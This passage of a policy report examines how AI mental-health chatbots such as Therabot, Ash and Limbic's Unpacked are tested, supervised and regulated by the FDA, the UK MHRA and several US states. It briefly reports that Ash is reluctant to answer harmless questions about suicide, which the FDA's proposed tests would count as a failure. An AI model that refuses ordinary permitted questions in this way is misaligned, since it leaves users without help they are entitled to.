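Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, told ScienceBlog that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, because it may face a wide range of high-risk situations. Cavalera and colleagues want clinicians to supervise these systems strictly. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders also asked for human supervision, and for clear routes to help, instead of blanket restrictions.

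The argument against close oversight begins with the shortage of clinicians. According to MedPath, Jacobson estimates that the US has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every mental health provider. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* mentions waits of more than 100 weeks for psychiatric services in parts of Hong Kong. If a clinician has to approve every reply, the chatbot is available only when a clinician is. Scult and colleagues say this would remove much of the value of support between sessions, and Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that reviewing every interaction could work at scale. The objection to reading everything is strong, but it applies only weakly to reviewing alerts, which took 28 reviewers a day in the example, compared with nearly 1,400 for reading everything.

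It is harder to assess how the loss of privacy affects what clients disclose. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* suggests that people may find it easier to tell an AI about embarrassing events because they don't have to face anyone. They could lose that ease if they know staff can read their messages. Therabot's clients had agreed to this, and Jacobson told Hepburn that they still felt able to let their guard down. However, people who dislike having their messages read would probably not have joined the trial.

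The problem may be greater when the reader is the client's own therapist. A client who has been hiding their drinking from their therapist, or is thinking of leaving the therapist, has good reason not to tell the coach. Grow Therapy could test this by randomly assigning clients to one of two versions, telling them which one they have, and comparing what they disclose. The therapist could read everything in one version and only safety alerts in the other.

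Oversight can also drive clients to a less supervised chatbot. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that a client whose coach is paused could switch to a general-purpose assistant. They believe clients value a supervised tool, but they don't report how many leave. If many do, a strict rule could make the company's own conversations safer while leaving its clients at greater risk.

Other clients want more human involvement. On the Indian hotline, 21.5% of the clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said they would prefer a human. Pham and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a human counsellor and an automated one that can pass them to a human if necessary. That would suit both groups, but some people who choose the automated counsellor may be hiding how bad things are, and they would depend on the software to detect this.

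## What must developers show regulators before and after release?

A developer's legal duties depend mainly on what it claims the product is for. In the US, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise it before sale. Software that only promises to help with everyday stress usually does not need authorisation. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker from the app company veisund, describes the wellness policy that the FDA revised in January 2026. The policy, which does not mention AI, covers claims about managing stress, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder disqualifies a product.

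### The same conversations under two sets of rules

Whether Ash needs the FDA's authorisation depends on how Slingshot AI markets it. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the agency's advisers in November 2025 that Ash supports people with stress and relationship problems. He argued that wellness products like it should not face overly prescriptive new rules. Yet Hull and colleagues' pilot tested Ash on people with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Slingshot AI would need authorisation to advertise Ash as a treatment for depression, but if it makes no such claim, the same clients can have the same conversations without authorisation.

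Hull said the company repeatedly tells users that Ash can't diagnose and that they must combine it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, considered the distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and a wellness label doesn't prevent that.

Regulators could instead judge products by how people use them, but then ChatGPT would arguably be a medical device too. The committee did not have to settle this, because its chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the meeting to products intended for diagnosis or treatment.

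### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. Members wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and exclude as few people as possible. They also wanted developers to measure more than PHQ-9 scores, including how well clients function in daily life and how often the system misses a safety problem. Testing would start under clinicians' oversight and proceed in steps.

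The Therabot and Limbic Care trials both fall short of this because of whom they excluded, and Therabot's also relied on a waiting list.

After release, members wanted developers to watch for drift (a change in how well the system performs over time), overuse, and use beyond the intended purpose. Clinicians and patients would need a clear way to report harm. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the evidence collected after release should mirror the evidence collected before it. This is sensible because nobody can tell whether a test result has held up if the developer later measures something else.

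The committee was much more cautious about selling such a product without a prescription. Among people who already have a diagnosis, members would consider this only for those with mild depression. They saw far greater risk in a chatbot that diagnoses depression by itself. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted specialists to run large controlled trials.

Speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted developers to analyse drift before authorisation, because he thinks the FDA too often approves first and evaluates problems later. Zuckerman called it nearly impossible to evaluate a constantly changing system, especially for an understaffed agency. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed Therabot, proposed that developers test continuously and the FDA audit how they do it. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute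 of Technology, Celi and Hilel, wanted developers to provide an interface that outsiders could use to run simulated crises. This would help researchers such as Kirgis and colleagues if the interface gave access to the whole product.

### What the FDA has done since

The committee only advises the FDA. By 4 September 2026, the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 authorisations. Moen checked the list on 29 September and found no generative product for a mental health condition. In July, the FDA had cleared Motivista, which is not conversational AI, for certain symptoms of schizophrenia. The agency plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, with no publication date.

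Moen found no public follow-up to the November meeting. However, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers all kinds of generative devices. It gives the clearest picture so far of what the agency might ask for, though it is not guidance and changes no policy.

Under the approach in the paper, developers would have to test the finished product. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate the "final user-facing device, as configured", not just the underlying model. Developers could not rely on good results from testing the model directly, without the product's prompt or safety classifier.

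Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the proposed tests would cover how soon a system escalates a developing emergency and whether it drifts out of its role over many turns. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, so Ash's reluctance to answer harmless questions about suicide could count against it. Judges, including language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the model being tested. The original SIM-VAIL scores for Claude would not qualify, because Claude models assigned them.

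The developer would then confirm the results in one of five more realistic ways:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the system responds to inputs from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** the system runs during real care, but its output stays hidden.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors talk to the system.
- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how it handles real cases.
- **Prospective study:** patients use it, sometimes in a randomised trial.

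Innolitics presents these methods in order of increasing rigour, but that order is less useful for a counselling system. Shadow deployment works well for software that reads scans, because the software's output doesn't change the scan. In a conversation, the client would answer the counsellor and never see the chatbot's reply, so shadow deployment becomes a reference-history test. Retrospective evaluation has the same limitation. Only the tests with actors and the prospective study clearly let the system build on its own replies while a person reacts to them.

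### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The discussion paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies win authorisation and would gain from such a change, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release covers one version of the model and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar exchange, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it in practice.

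How well this trade-off works depends on how quickly monitoring detects harm. Suppose an update doubles the share of at-risk conversations that contain a dangerous reply, from 1% to 2%. In 900 at-risk conversations, reviewers would expect to find nine with a dangerous reply at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If they raised the alarm at 15, they would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase, and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed.

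If 1% of conversations involve a risk, as in the random sample from Ash, reviewers would have to read 90,000 conversations to find those 900. A service with 1,000 conversations a day would need three months to accumulate that many, and its clients would be using the worse version in the meantime. A safety classifier could pick out the likely cases and save most of the reading, but collecting the conversations would still take three months, and reviewers would not see the cases the classifier missed. Rerunning the original tests takes hours, so a developer can do that before an update reaches anyone. Monitoring should therefore supplement these tests rather than replace them.

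### When does an update require new tests?

A change to an authorised device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application, unless the change falls within a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already reviewed. In the plan, the developer lists expected changes and how it will test them. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress formally authorised them.

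These plans suit changes that the developer controls. But many counselling products run on another company's model, which that company may update without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 in October 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. The agency is also considering a confidential file in which model developers could describe their models to its reviewers. Filing would be voluntary, so a counselling service would still need its supplier to keep the version fixed or announce updates in advance.

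Lenz also points out that current quality rules call for new checks when a developer changes the design, but a generative product's performance can drift without any distinct change. Testing at regular intervals would cover both cases.

*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing views. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away.

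### Patients before authorisation

The FDA already allows live use before authorisation in one programme. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that selected companies may offer unauthorised devices to patients in ACCESS, a payment model of the public insurer Medicare. Eligible conditions include depression and anxiety. The device must accompany clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA asks companies for evidence that the device is adequately safe, a plan for collecting data from real use, and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects them to apply for authorisation eventually.

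Limbic is one of the first four participants in the FDA pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes its service, Unpacked. A voice agent gives 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. Clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over. MedTech Dive reports that another participant, SonderMind, will offer an app alongside therapy or medication. The app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

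TEMPO should produce the scarcest kind of evidence, from real patients using a complete product over time. But the FDA's list of what companies should submit, which includes performance goals and a statistical plan, does not include a comparison group. Without one, a fall in symptoms among Unpacked's patients would not show that Unpacked works, since people on Therabot's waiting list improved too. Limbic could solve this by randomly choosing some patients to start a few weeks later than others. Patients may also have less protection than in an ordinary trial, because companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review.

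### The UK regulator

In the UK, a product's intended purpose also determines whether it is a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, and products above the lowest risk class need a certificate from an outside body. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in Class IIa, the next class up. Developers must tell the certifying body about substantial changes to the product. Since June 2025, regulations for Great Britain have also required device makers to follow a plan for monitoring products in use and to report serious incidents.

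The MHRA has not yet settled how to test generative systems for mental health. On 23 November, its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a regulatory sandbox, in which developers and regulators work out suitable tests together. According to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026), the agency runs the sandbox with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments, and will examine what evidence developers should provide. Applications have only just opened, so there are no results yet.

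### What US states demand of the live system

Illinois has the strictest of the main state laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Good test results do not exempt a product from these rules. Limbic's product Unpacked uses a voice agent to conduct CBT under a clinician's oversight. Offering it in Illinois would appear to break the law, even though the FDA has admitted it to TEMPO. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether it applies again depends on what the developer claims the product does.

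California and New York regulate companion chatbots, a category broad enough to include many support apps. New York's rules, in Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025 and require operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours during continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish their protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to help. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

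These are low standards for the conversation itself. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested all recommended outside help, but differed widely in how they handled a refusal. California's annual count of referrals won't show those differences or how many people at risk received no referral, and a company whose classifier misses more cases will report fewer referrals.

Utah comes closer to requiring evidence. House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, gives the developer of a mental health chatbot a legal defence if it files a policy with the state and follows it. The policy must provide for licensed therapists to take part in development and for testing before release and regularly afterwards. Fierce Healthcare reports that several other states are introducing measures to curb autonomous AI therapy.

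| Rules | Evidence before release | Evidence from live use | New tests after a model update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, authorised device | Tests of the product, often a trial | Reports of serious harm, any agreed monitoring | Yes for significant changes, under a new application or an agreed plan |
| FDA, wellness product | None | None | No |
| TEMPO | Evidence of adequate safety | Patient outcomes and interim reports | No published rule |
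| UK, Class IIa device | Review by an outside body | Monitoring plan, reports of serious incidents | Substantial changes go back to that body |
| Illinois | None, as AI may not conduct therapy | None | No |
| California | A published crisis protocol | Yearly count of referrals from 2027 | No |
| New York | A crisis protocol | None | No |
| Utah, for the legal defence | Testing | Regular testing and review | Only as part of regular testing |

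Testing the model alone is not sufficient under any of these regimes. Most of the state laws don't require any test results.

### Strict limits or wider access

Supporters of wider access point to the shortage of therapists. Jacobson warned the committee against rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription, because people already use general-purpose models without any such rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The head of one small company told the committee that small companies find the process expensive.

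Abrams and Zuckerman want rigorous trials first, partly because the FDA has cleared digital products on limited evidence before. Abrams also fears that a company could use an authorisation to defend itself when harmed clients seek compensation. Committee members worried that poorer patients might get chatbots while others get human therapists. That concern weakens the argument that chatbots improve access to care, because a cheap chatbot could become a reason not to hire the therapists an area lacks.

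The effect of a ban depends largely on what clients would use instead. If Illinois keeps a supervised therapy product off the market, some clients will see a therapist, but others will turn to a general assistant that has never claimed to offer therapy and that no clinician supervises. The ban would then protect the first group but might harm the second. No study has compared the sizes of these groups, and the proportions probably differ between a city with many therapists and a rural county with none.

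A rule that requires trials only for treatment claims restricts access less, since developers can still sell a product for wellness without a trial. But it also gives them a reason to avoid treatment claims. A company that keeps to wellness language avoids the trial, the monitoring and the rules on updates, even though its users may be as depressed as those of a product sold as treatment. Regulators could reduce this incentive by basing some duties on how a product is used instead of what its developer claims. California and New York already do this for crisis protocols, and they could extend it to incident reports and to repeating safety tests after each model update.
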